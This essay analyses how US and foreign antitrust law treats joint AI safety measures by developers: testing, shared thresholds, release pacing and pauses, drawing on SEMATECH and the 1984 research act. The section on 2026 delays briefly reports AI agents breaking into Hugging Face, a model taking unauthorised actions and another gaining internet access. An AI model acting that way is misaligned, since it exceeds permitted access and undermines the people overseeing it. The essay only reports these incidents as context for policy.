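Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover genuine attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, whatever the motive. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this includes attempts to persuade executive officials.

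The July statement, Amodei's request for a waiver and any joint campaign for AI legislation should therefore be safe, whether or not they succeed. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. But a footnote in *Pennington* allows a judge to admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose and character of other conduct. So a jury might still hear about Amodei's request for a waiver, even though he can't be liable for making it.

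The protection doesn't extend to a slowdown meant to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. They wanted a change in the law and got it, but the Supreme Court still held their boycott illegal per se. AI developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would have the same problem. They could ask for the law together, but each would have to decide on its own whether to stop training.

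The companies may also invoke the doctrine for their replies to Amodei, since he was partly addressing the government. This argument is strongest for Altman's support for federal safety requirements and weaker for private talks about what the companies themselves would do.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down several times in 2026, and each gave reasons that concerned its own models:

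- OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.
- OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
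- OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended.
- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic's delay was different because it did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer, including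 speed limits on AI that improves itself.

These delays are probably lawful, since each company can give its own reasons for waiting. They give a developer time to repair a known fault or finish testing a model. That may be enough when the risk comes mainly from the developer's own systems.

### What can a company achieve by slowing down alone?

A company can also influence its competitors by acting alone, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. His best example is embedded evaluators, since OpenAI took no more than a day to promise to match Anthropic's commitment.

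A delay is harder to spread this way, because a competitor that ignores it gains time. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Firms can sometimes sustain a slowdown without an agreement if they watch each other. In the game from the first section, each firm gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4. Suppose the firms play many rounds, each firm values each round half as much as the one before, and each will hold back until it sees the other rush.

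- If firm A always holds back, it gets 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6.
- If A rushes and firm B notices after one round, A gets 4 at first. Both firms then rush for good, which is worth another 1 to A, so its total is 5.
- If B takes two rounds to notice, A gets 4 + 2 before B reacts and another 0.5 afterwards, for a total of 6.5.

So A holds back if B would notice quickly, and rushes otherwise. Economists call this tacit coordination, and it isn't illegal in itself, even when it keeps prices high. Tacit coordination gives embedded evaluators a second use, because if they can publish what they find, each company can learn whether the others are being careful without exchanging promises.

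But evaluators can only report what they see. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also notes that Amodei's concerns had not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

A company that stops alone also leaves its competitors free to keep training their models. Partly for this reason, a report favours a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries, according to a summary published by Fudan University.

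The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the current delays are far too short, and estimates that Anthropic's will put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. In the group's response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, even a joint slowdown by every American developer would not be enough without an international deal. But Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

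Tacit coordination is also likely to fail when the stakes are highest. In the repeated game, A holds back because B can respond in later rounds. A company that expected its next model to secure a permanent lead would have little reason to worry about later rounds. Amodei's concern about AI that builds its own successors makes this a practical problem, because the first developer to build such AI might get too far ahead for anyone to respond.

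## What legal protection could be given, and what would each kind cover?

AI companies that agree with each other to delay need more legal protection than companies that delay on their own and hope their rivals will follow. Protection ranges from a federal agency's statement that it doesn't intend to sue, which is the weakest kind, to a law that orders every developer to stop. Several statutes and proposals fall in between, including a bill before Congress that would protect a joint slowdown, although its sponsors present it as a defence against Chinese espionage.

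### Letters and guidelines from the agencies

Before starting a joint project, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The department can also decline to take a position. A favourable letter covers only the department's intentions on the day it is issued, and the department can still sue later. But according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case over a plan it had cleared, as long as the companies disclosed everything. Executives who could otherwise face prison would value that record.

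The FTC's version is an advisory opinion. If the commissioners themselves issue one, they won't proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith and stopped the conduct when they withdrew it. FTC staff can also write an opinion, but it doesn't bind the commissioners.

Both procedures often take months, but the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days, and the Justice Department soon cleared a plan by competing distributors to get medical supplies to hospitals.

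The department also publishes the request and its reply. This would do little harm to companies that wanted to test each other's models, but it would give customers a description of any agreement to pause, and those customers could still sue.

Guidelines cover whole classes of agreement, so companies don't have to apply. The 2000 guidelines had one safe harbor based on market share and another that covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could still do similar research. An agreement among all the leading American developers would have met that condition only if the agencies counted smaller or foreign companies as rivals.

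In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the withdrawn guidelines. RAND, the Mercatus Center and others asked them to address AI security. By the summer of 2026, according to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on it, although the Trump administration had pledged in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

New guidance could settle many doubts about joint testing and perhaps about common thresholds, but it is unlikely to help with a pause. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. In the reply quoted in the headline, the administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out.

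### The cybersecurity act of 2015

Cybersecurity went through the same sequence a decade earlier. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies remained unsure, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of it.

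Under the exemption, companies may exchange information about threats and help each other prevent or investigate attacks without anyone's approval. The exemption binds courts, federal agencies and private plaintiffs, and it also applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

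AI developers can already use the act when hackers try to steal a model. Distillation is a harder case, because the act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and Chinese companies have often distilled American models through ordinary-looking accounts. The act doesn't cover a model's ability to help design a pathogen, because that isn't a threat to a computer system. It therefore protects a small part of joint testing and doesn't cover agreements on thresholds, release pacing or a pause.

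The act is also close to expiring, as a stopgap law keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

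An expiry date would be a bigger problem for a pause agreement than for an exchange of threat reports. Companies can stop sending reports when the law lapses and start again later, but developers halfway through a joint pause would have to resume training or risk treble damages.

### The bill of July 2026, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would create an exemption for AI modelled on the 2015 act. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version, H.R. 9914. It covers six risks:

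- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, trains or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
- AI gives substantial help to someone developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure seriously enough to affect security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
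- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Outsiders get unauthorised access to AI, including by distillation, and this creates one of the other risks or benefits one of the four countries.

Amodei's fear of AI that builds its own successors closely matches the fifth risk. The list omits many ordinary complaints about AI, such as chatbots encouraging delusions or giving bad medical advice. Companies that wanted common standards for these problems would have to rely on existing law.

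The bill protects two kinds of conduct. The first is exchanging information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so this would protect most joint testing. The second is when companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the release, use, development or training of AI. Before the delay begins, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a notice that names the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for an answer, and the bill doesn't limit how long the delay can last.

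Both kinds of conduct must have an "exclusive purpose", but the bill lets "an insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes. If five developers agreed to hold back models that could help build biological weapons, one salesman's remark that the delay would keep an older model selling probably wouldn't defeat their defence. The defence would fail if several of their boards had approved the delay mainly to save money on computing.

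Like the 2015 act, the bill lists conduct it does not permit, including price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information. But the list applies only to the clause on information and assistance, and it omits the 2015 act's references to customer lists and future competitive plans. Omitting future plans helps developers who agree on a delay, because they have to discuss those plans.

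The clause on delays also doesn't specify whose AI the companies may limit, so cloud providers might argue that it lets them refuse computing power to a developer that won't join a pause. They would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose. Congress could rule out the argument by applying the ban on boycotts to both clauses.

To use the exemption as a defence in court, companies would have to show it was more likely than not that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. A customer could still sue, and would often get to see internal documents before a judge ruled on the defence. If the defence failed, ordinary antitrust law would apply, including treble damages. The bill has no fallback to single damages like the one in the research act of the 1980s.

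Customers might not learn about a delay from the notice, because the bill keeps notices secret and lets the government use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The bill also does not address past conduct, so it would probably not help the defendants in *Buist*.

The foreign free-rider objection appears in the last clause, on injunctions. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a delay, even one made in good faith, by showing that the delay is likely to increase the covered risks overall. If American developers announced a six-month training pause, the Attorney General could argue that Chinese developers would use the time to build dangerous AI, which is itself a covered risk. If the court agreed, the companies would lose their protection against an injunction under ordinary antitrust law. Private plaintiffs couldn't use this argument to win damages.

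The bill would protect a slowdown as well as security cooperation, provided the slowdown addressed a named danger. A shared safety threshold would fit well because it identifies the danger. A pause until developers had fixed a known loss of control would also fit. A flat 60-day wait before every release would be harder to defend because some of the delayed models might pose no covered risk.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences, and doesn't mention delays. Google's endorsement refers to threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks. Just Security, whose contributors advised the sponsors, is more open about the clause on delays and gives a reason for it that should appeal to people worried about China.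 If several American companies have similar new models, Chinese developers need access to only one of them to distil it. A joint agreement to limit early access could prevent this. A court would apply the clause as written, whatever the sponsors emphasised, but some supporters in Congress might turn against it once they saw how much it covered.

### The Latta amendment and the defense bill

The earliest version was the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered to the House defense bill in June. It protected companies that exchanged information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" to delay AI. The amendment required notice of the delay but lacked the clause expressly protecting agreements to delay. A plaintiff could have argued that the companies were free to discuss a pause but still liable for carrying it out.

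Latta's version also gave the government more control. Companies had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and lost their protection if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. A new administration could have withdrawn protection from an existing pause by making that determination, whereas under the July bill the Attorney General has to persuade a court.

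Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July. It left out the FTC but kept the narrower wording about exchanging information. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which means senators could still call it up. Ten days later, the two introduced the separate bill with its broader protection.

The defense bill is an attractive place for an exemption because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in it. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In early December 2026, AI companies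 still had no exemption for safety agreements.

### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Companies may not need a new statute if the president is willing to help. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity act, section 708 has no expiry date.

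A federal official chairs the companies' meetings, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor them. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Once the government has approved and published the agreement, companies that follow it have a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law. They don't have to prove an exclusive purpose, but they lose the defence if a plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

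The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. An AI agreement could take longer because officials would need to understand the models and decide which measurements to trust.

An agreement on joint testing or common thresholds would fit section 708 of the Defense Production Act fairly well. Using the section for a pause would be new, because governments have mostly used the act to get more of something they need. But the wording of section 708 doesn't require an increase in supply, so a president who considered uncontrolled AI a direct threat could reasonably try to use it for a pause. An administration that sees the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to do so.

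### A legal duty to stop

A law could instead order every developer to stop when a model reaches a set danger level. The developers would then have no agreement for a court to examine. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where landlords challenged a city's rent ceilings as a form of price-fixing. The Court held that the ceilings did not result from an agreement among the landlords, because the city had imposed them.

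This protection works only if the government makes the decision itself. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California had required wine sellers to follow prices that producers set. The Supreme Court ruled against the scheme because the state enforced the producers' prices without reviewing them. A state could order AI developers to stop at a threshold it had chosen, but its legal position would be much weaker if it simply enforced whatever pause the developers had agreed among themselves.

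Congress has more freedom because it can make exceptions to the antitrust laws. But a federal duty protects only the conduct it requires. If a law required a 30-day wait and companies agreed to wait 90 days, they would still need protection for the other 60 days.

Passing a new law could take years, but the government can sometimes act much faster under existing powers. Just Security reports that the executive branch put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concern about their capabilities. Such an order restricts foreign access without requiring any agreement between companies, but it doesn't give the government a general power to stop training.

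### Why American relief does not bind other countries

American developers also sell in Europe, and an American exemption doesn't change European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pause would do at least two of these. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

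In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, some of the producers accused of fixing prices for European buyers were American companies that tried to rely on a federal statute exempting their export association from American antitrust law. The European Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't matter, because American law allowed the association's conduct but did not require it. A legal duty to stop would therefore give American developers a better argument in Europe than an exemption would, though the Court did not decide whether a duty would be enough.

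European law allows some restrictive agreements. The companies must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Shared testing could meet these conditions. A pause would have trouble meeting the competition condition if every leading developer joined. The European Commission stopped clearing individual agreements in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this doesn't bind national courts.

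China's Anti-Monopoly Law also applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. It forbids agreements between competitors to limit output or restrict the development of new technology, except some that serve the public interest. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a Chinese case against them might be hard to bring. Companies with other business there are more exposed. In February 2025 the Chinese regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Google on the day new American tariffs took effect, and later dropped it. A joint American slowdown could give Beijing another opportunity to apply pressure, even though the slowdown might benefit Chinese AI developers.

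### The instruments compared

The table covers only American law. Its entries on what each instrument would cover are judgements, except where the statute or bill settles the matter.

| Instrument | Who grants it | Whom it binds | Time needed | Joint testing | Common thresholds | Release pacing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | No one; they state how the agencies expect to act | Inquiry open since February 2026 | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |
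| Review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | At most the agency that issued it | Often months; a week promised in 2020 | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2015 cybersecurity act | Congress | Courts, agencies and private plaintiffs | None, but expires 11 December 2026 | Only for ordinary cyber threats | No | No | No |
| S. 5105 as introduced | Congress | Courts, agencies and private plaintiffs, except for some injunctions | Not yet law; afterwards only a notice | Yes, for covered risks | Yes, with notice | Yes, if tied to a specific risk | Yes, if tied to a specific risk |
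| Section 708 agreement | President, with the Attorney General's approval | Courts, agencies and private plaintiffs | About three months in 2020 | Yes | Yes | Possible but untested | Possible but untested |
| Legal duty to stop | Congress, a state or an authorised agency | Every developer under the duty | Days for some orders, perhaps years for a statute | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | If the law requires it |

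## What does the antitrust relief of the 1980s for research and chipmaking show?

In 1984, Congress loosened antitrust law for competing technology companies that wanted to do research together, because it feared Japanese rivals. The law has since been expanded and is still in force. AI developers could use it today for joint testing, but it would not protect an agreement to slow development.

### Fear of Japan

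President Ronald Reagan proposed the change in September 1983. In *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness*, Reagan (1983) accepted that competition usually serves the economy best. But he argued that in developing technology "cooperation is necessary if American industry is to compete internationally", and that treble damages discouraged such cooperation.

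The concern about competitiveness had a basis. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1986) reports that the United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. Japan's trade ministry could exempt joint research from Japanese antitrust law and helped fund large projects. Members of Congress wanted American companies to have similar freedom. The House passed its bill by 417 to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 0.

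The evidence that antitrust law held back research was much weaker. A Commerce Department official testified that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive risk treble damages on a joint project. Justice Department officials also blamed legal uncertainty, but couldn't name a venture it had prevented. Several law professors objected that the law already permitted most joint research. One of them, Joseph Brodley, thought companies avoided joint ventures mainly because they are hard to manage.

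Both sides could cite the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research venture with more than 20 shareholders. A law firm threatened the participants with an antitrust suit, and the founders reported that fear of liability had made many companies hesitate. But the venture went ahead without waiting for Congress, and its shareholders invested $600 million and employed 260 scientists.

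Supporters of relief for AI companies have slightly better evidence than supporters of the 1984 act had. They too rely heavily on reports of lawyers' private advice, but Meserole, in testimony about distillation, identified a particular discussion that companies avoided.

### What research partners get

Under the U.S. *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover single rather than treble damages. The rule of reason applies automatically to anyone who makes or carries out a contract for such a venture, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

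To limit the damages they could owe, the partners have to notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. They identify each partner and describe the venture's nature and objectives, without giving details of the research. One of the agencies then publishes a general description, normally within 30 days. After that, the limit covers the conduct described in the notice, though a winning plaintiff also gets interest and legal costs. If the partners win and the suit was frivolous or in bad faith, the plaintiff has to pay their legal costs.

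In the earlier example of a lawyer weighing a $500 million case over joint testing, a notice would cut the expected cost from $30 million to $10 million, before interest and fees. The partners don't need anyone's approval to file one, so a notice is an easy way to make a cautious lawyer more comfortable.

Wright reports that Congress also wanted courts applying the act to count overseas researchers when they define a research market, and the current law mentions "worldwide capacity". Wright would include any outside firm that could realistically disrupt a plan to slow research. Competition from Chinese developers could therefore help American defendants, because a joint venture can do less harm to competition if customers can easily turn to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

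This would be awkward for developers that wanted a slowdown. They would want to show in court that Chinese companies could quickly replace whatever the developers held back, but show the opposite in Congress, where the foreign free-rider objection would otherwise be very strong.

### Production in 1993 and standards in 2004

Congress extended the law to joint production with the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, whose stated purpose was to strengthen American competitiveness in world markets. Congress based the change on a modest finding, that companies might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation.

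A production venture gets the rule of reason wherever it operates, but has to meet two conditions to limit damages:

- Its main production facilities are in the United States.
- Each party, and anyone who controls it, is American or comes from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans as favourably as its own citizens in joint production.

If OpenAI and Google built a model together for safety research and trained it in American data centres, they could probably meet both conditions. Ventures that only do research don't have to meet either, so a joint testing project could in principle include Mistral from France or even DeepSeek from China and still qualify for limited damages under American law. However, export controls might restrict what the partners could share.

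The U.S. *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* gave the same protections to bodies that write technical standards. They qualify only if they work openly, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and decide by consensus. The companies that take part get no protection, and the law firm Venable (2004) reported significant criticism of this gap. Congress reasoned that these companies often gain from an antitrust violation, while the standards body does not. The steel companies that packed the meeting in *Allied Tube* would still be liable.

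The Frontier Model Forum probably wouldn't qualify as a standards body in its present form, because a group of six large developers does not balance the interests of everyone affected. A group that also included customers, smaller developers and independent researchers might. Felstead asks whether the shared auditor in a pausing scheme could qualify. Even if it could, only the auditor would be protected, and the developers that stopped work would still face treble damages.

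### Which AI safety agreements would qualify?

Section 4301 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, now part of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, defines a joint venture to include experiments, systematic study, tests of engineering techniques and exchanges of research information. Felstead expects this to cover joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and exchanges of technical benchmarks. Incident reports should also qualify if they contain research information and the companies exchange them under a contract. Informal calls between researchers would not be guaranteed the rule of reason, because the guarantee requires a contract.

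The definition then excludes several kinds of agreement, three of which matter for a slowdown:

- limits on what a partner sells or provides, with narrow exceptions for the venture's own results
- limits on what a partner produces outside the venture
- limits on a partner's other research and development, unless they are reasonably needed to stop someone misusing the venture's results or a partner's secrets

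The relief excludes limits on sales, so it would not cover a promise to wait 60 days before each release. It also excludes limits on other research, so it would not cover most promises to stop training. Developers might reply that they needed the pause for their joint safety research, because testers can't keep up with a stream of new models. A general clause allows restrictions "reasonably required to carry out the purpose" of a venture, but it doesn't apply to limits on sales, production or other research.

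The exception for secrets is useful for joint testing. OpenAI could insist that Google employees who had tested its unreleased model stay off Google's training team for six months. The two companies couldn't use the exception to justify a halt to training, because a halt would go far beyond protecting anyone's secrets.

Developers could try to avoid the exclusions by training their next model together in a joint laboratory. The exclusion of production limits doesn't cover the venture's own output, so the laboratory could probably set its own pace. But the relief wouldn't protect a promise by the partners not to train rival models elsewhere, and without that promise, slowing the joint laboratory might achieve little.

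Ordinary antitrust law applies to an agreement that the act excludes. Such an agreement isn't automatically illegal, because a court might still judge it under the rule of reason. The act excludes activities rather than whole contracts, so a contract that combined testing with a pause should keep its protection for the testing, though developers would still be wise to put the two in separate contracts.

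| Agreement | Covered by the act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Probably | Exchange of research information, if under a contract |
| Testing each other's models | Yes | Experiment and testing |
| Building a model together for safety research | Yes | Research or joint production; the 1993 conditions may apply |
| Common safety thresholds | Only the standards body | The 2004 act leaves out the companies that take part |
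| Release pacing | No | It limits what partners provide |
| Limits on training | Almost never | They restrict partners' other research |
| Full pause | No | It restricts research, production or both |

Felstead proposes that the exclusion of output limits not apply to pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. To protect a pause in training, Congress would also have to change the clause on partners' other research.

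Even under an amended act, an agreement to pause AI development might still violate antitrust law. Developers would avoid automatic condemnation and treble damages, but courts would still judge the agreement under the rule of reason. Wright cites the congressional report on the 1984 act for the view that an agreement to slow innovation would be highly anticompetitive, so developers would have to defend a pause against the stated views of the Congress that wrote the law.

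### How SEMATECH worked

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in worldwide sales of computer chips. In 1987, fourteen leading American producers, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a consortium based in Austin, Texas, to improve chip manufacturing. Members paid dues based on their sales, and the Defense Department contributed $100 million a year.

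Under the chapter of the United States Code titled *Semiconductor Research* (2015), federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half the cost of SEMATECH's research. SEMATECH had to pass its results to members quickly and hire an independent auditor. Congress justified the funding partly on military grounds, warning that American forces would come to depend on foreign chip technology.

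SEMATECH at first planned to develop manufacturing processes on a shared production line. But its members competed on the quality of their processes and didn't want to reveal the best ones. They had a common interest in better machines, because they bought from many of the same American suppliers, some of which were losing ground to Nikon and Canon of Japan. Within a few years SEMATECH was mainly paying suppliers to improve their equipment, testing the results and telling suppliers what the industry needed.

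AI developers are likely to make a similar choice. Their training methods are among their most valuable secrets, so they will probably cooperate more readily on the tests, security and tools they all need.

SEMATECH at first excluded foreign companies and their American subsidiaries. In 1994 it decided to give up federal funding, which ended two years later. It then began to admit foreign companies, partly to share the high cost of moving the industry to larger silicon wafers. In 1998 Hyundai of South Korea, Philips of the Netherlands, Siemens of Germany, the French-Italian STMicroelectronics and TSMC of Taiwan joined a new international branch.

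Foreign chipmakers benefited from SEMATECH even before they could join. Equipment suppliers need customers around the world to pay for their research, so competitors abroad could eventually buy machines that SEMATECH had helped to improve. SEMATECH's members tolerated this because they needed suppliers that could stay in business. It is hard to say how much foreign firms gained overall, since a better machine also reflects years of the supplier's own work.

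A separate consortium shows how much foreign firms can gain from American research. In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD signed an agreement with three Energy Department laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns on chips. Schacht and McLoughlin report in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* that some critics objected to foreign equipment suppliers using the results. The Dutch company ASML later joined the work, and Felstead notes that it now has a "near-total monopoly" on the technology.

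American chipmakers got the machines they wanted, but no American company makes them. China gained much less, because Dutch export controls prevent ASML from selling the machines there. A country can tolerate large foreign gains if they go to an ally that will restrict sales to the country's main rival. AI developers considering a pause can't assume the gains would go to an ally, since the foreign companies most likely to catch up are Chinese.

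### Did SEMATECH work?

In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SEMATECH had shown how a consortium could improve an American industry's technological position, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*.

The best-known economic study is less favourable. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members with other American chip companies, using financial data on all the publicly traded firms. They considered two ways in which the consortium might change members' research:

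- Membership might commit companies to spend more on research that also benefited their competitors. A subsidy could then make sense, because companies tend to underinvest in such research.
- Membership might let companies share work that they would otherwise have duplicated. They would then spend less in total, and would have good reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members cut their research spending by roughly $300 million a year, three times the federal subsidy. This supports the explanation that members shared work. SEMATECH's survival after federal funding ended is also consistent with that explanation, since members evidently thought the consortium was worth paying for.

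The estimate is uncertain. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) describes the fall in spending as small and of only marginal statistical significance. SEMATECH's members were also leading producers, so they might have changed their budgets after 1987 for reasons that didn't affect smaller firms. And if better equipment helped both members and non-members, comparing them would miss that benefit.

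American producers regained the lead in world chip sales by 1993, but SEMATECH was not solely responsible. A 1986 trade agreement had pressured Japan to stop selling chips cheaply and to buy more American ones. Intel grew rapidly as personal computers spread. South Korean companies took memory chip sales from Japanese ones, and Japan's economy slowed sharply after 1990. Because these changes happened within a few years of each other, nobody can isolate SEMATECH's contribution with much confidence.

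Lower spending by members could help or harm AI safety. Two developers that share a test don't have to pay for it twice, and can use the savings to test for something else. But they may both miss the same faults. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each developer's own test has a 70 percent chance of finding a dangerous fault, and that the tests are independent. Running both tests on a model would find the fault 91 percent of the time, while running one shared test would find it 70 percent of the time.

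Congress had a similar concern about research in general. Wright notes that when fewer groups pursue independent projects, a mistake by one of them does more harm. Developers could keep much of the benefit of cooperation by sharing results while still designing some tests separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

### Did research ventures help companies collude?

Companies that meet to discuss research can also discuss prices. Economists have looked for signs of this among the ventures that filed notices under the 1984 act.

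Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, studied the market shares of companies in joint research ventures. Members should win customers from outsiders if they use the research to cut their costs, and lose customers if they use their meetings to keep prices high. They found the loss of market share expected from collusion where direct competitors were linked through several ventures at once. Ventures between companies that didn't compete appeared to make them more efficient.

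*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) examines how participation in research ventures changed after 1993, when the Justice Department made it easier for the first cartel member who confessed to escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier but didn't reduce the benefits of joint research, so it shouldn't have discouraged companies that only wanted to do research. Using ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, Sovinsky estimated that the change reduced the probability of joining one by 34 percent among telecommunications firms, 33 percent among computer and chip manufacturers, and 27 percent among oil refiners.

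Both studies infer collusion from indirect signs, and neither shows that a particular venture fixed prices. Other changes after 1993 could have affected companies' decisions to join. Congress also extended the act to production in 1993, but that should have attracted more companies, so it can't easily explain Sovinsky's result. Together, the studies make it likely that some ventures helped their members collude, even though the act doesn't protect agreements that divide markets or unnecessary exchanges of price information.

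The overlapping links between leading AI developers, through the Frontier Model Forum, Project Glasswing and joint tests, resemble the pattern that worried Duso and colleagues. Wright describes the precautions taken by a research venture of pump manufacturers, which the Justice Department approved in 1985 after the members agreed to use an independent contractor and keep records of all meetings and telephone calls. The venture's directors could not be responsible for pricing or marketing at their own companies. AI developers could adopt the same rules without making their tests any less useful.

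### Relief for doing more and relief for doing less

The 1984 act was meant to help American companies develop technology faster. One of its supporters, Representative Carlos Moorhead, said its overriding purpose was to "encourage American companies to compete more effectively in the international marketplace", and he wanted every provision read with that purpose in mind. The act is therefore a poor precedent for a pacing agreement, under which the same kind of companies would develop or release technology more slowly.

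Congress could support joint testing, shared safety research and common security tools for the reasons it gave in 1984. This work can save money, improve products and help American companies sell them to cautious customers abroad. Cooperation against distillation fits those reasons even better, because it directly protects American companies from foreign copying.

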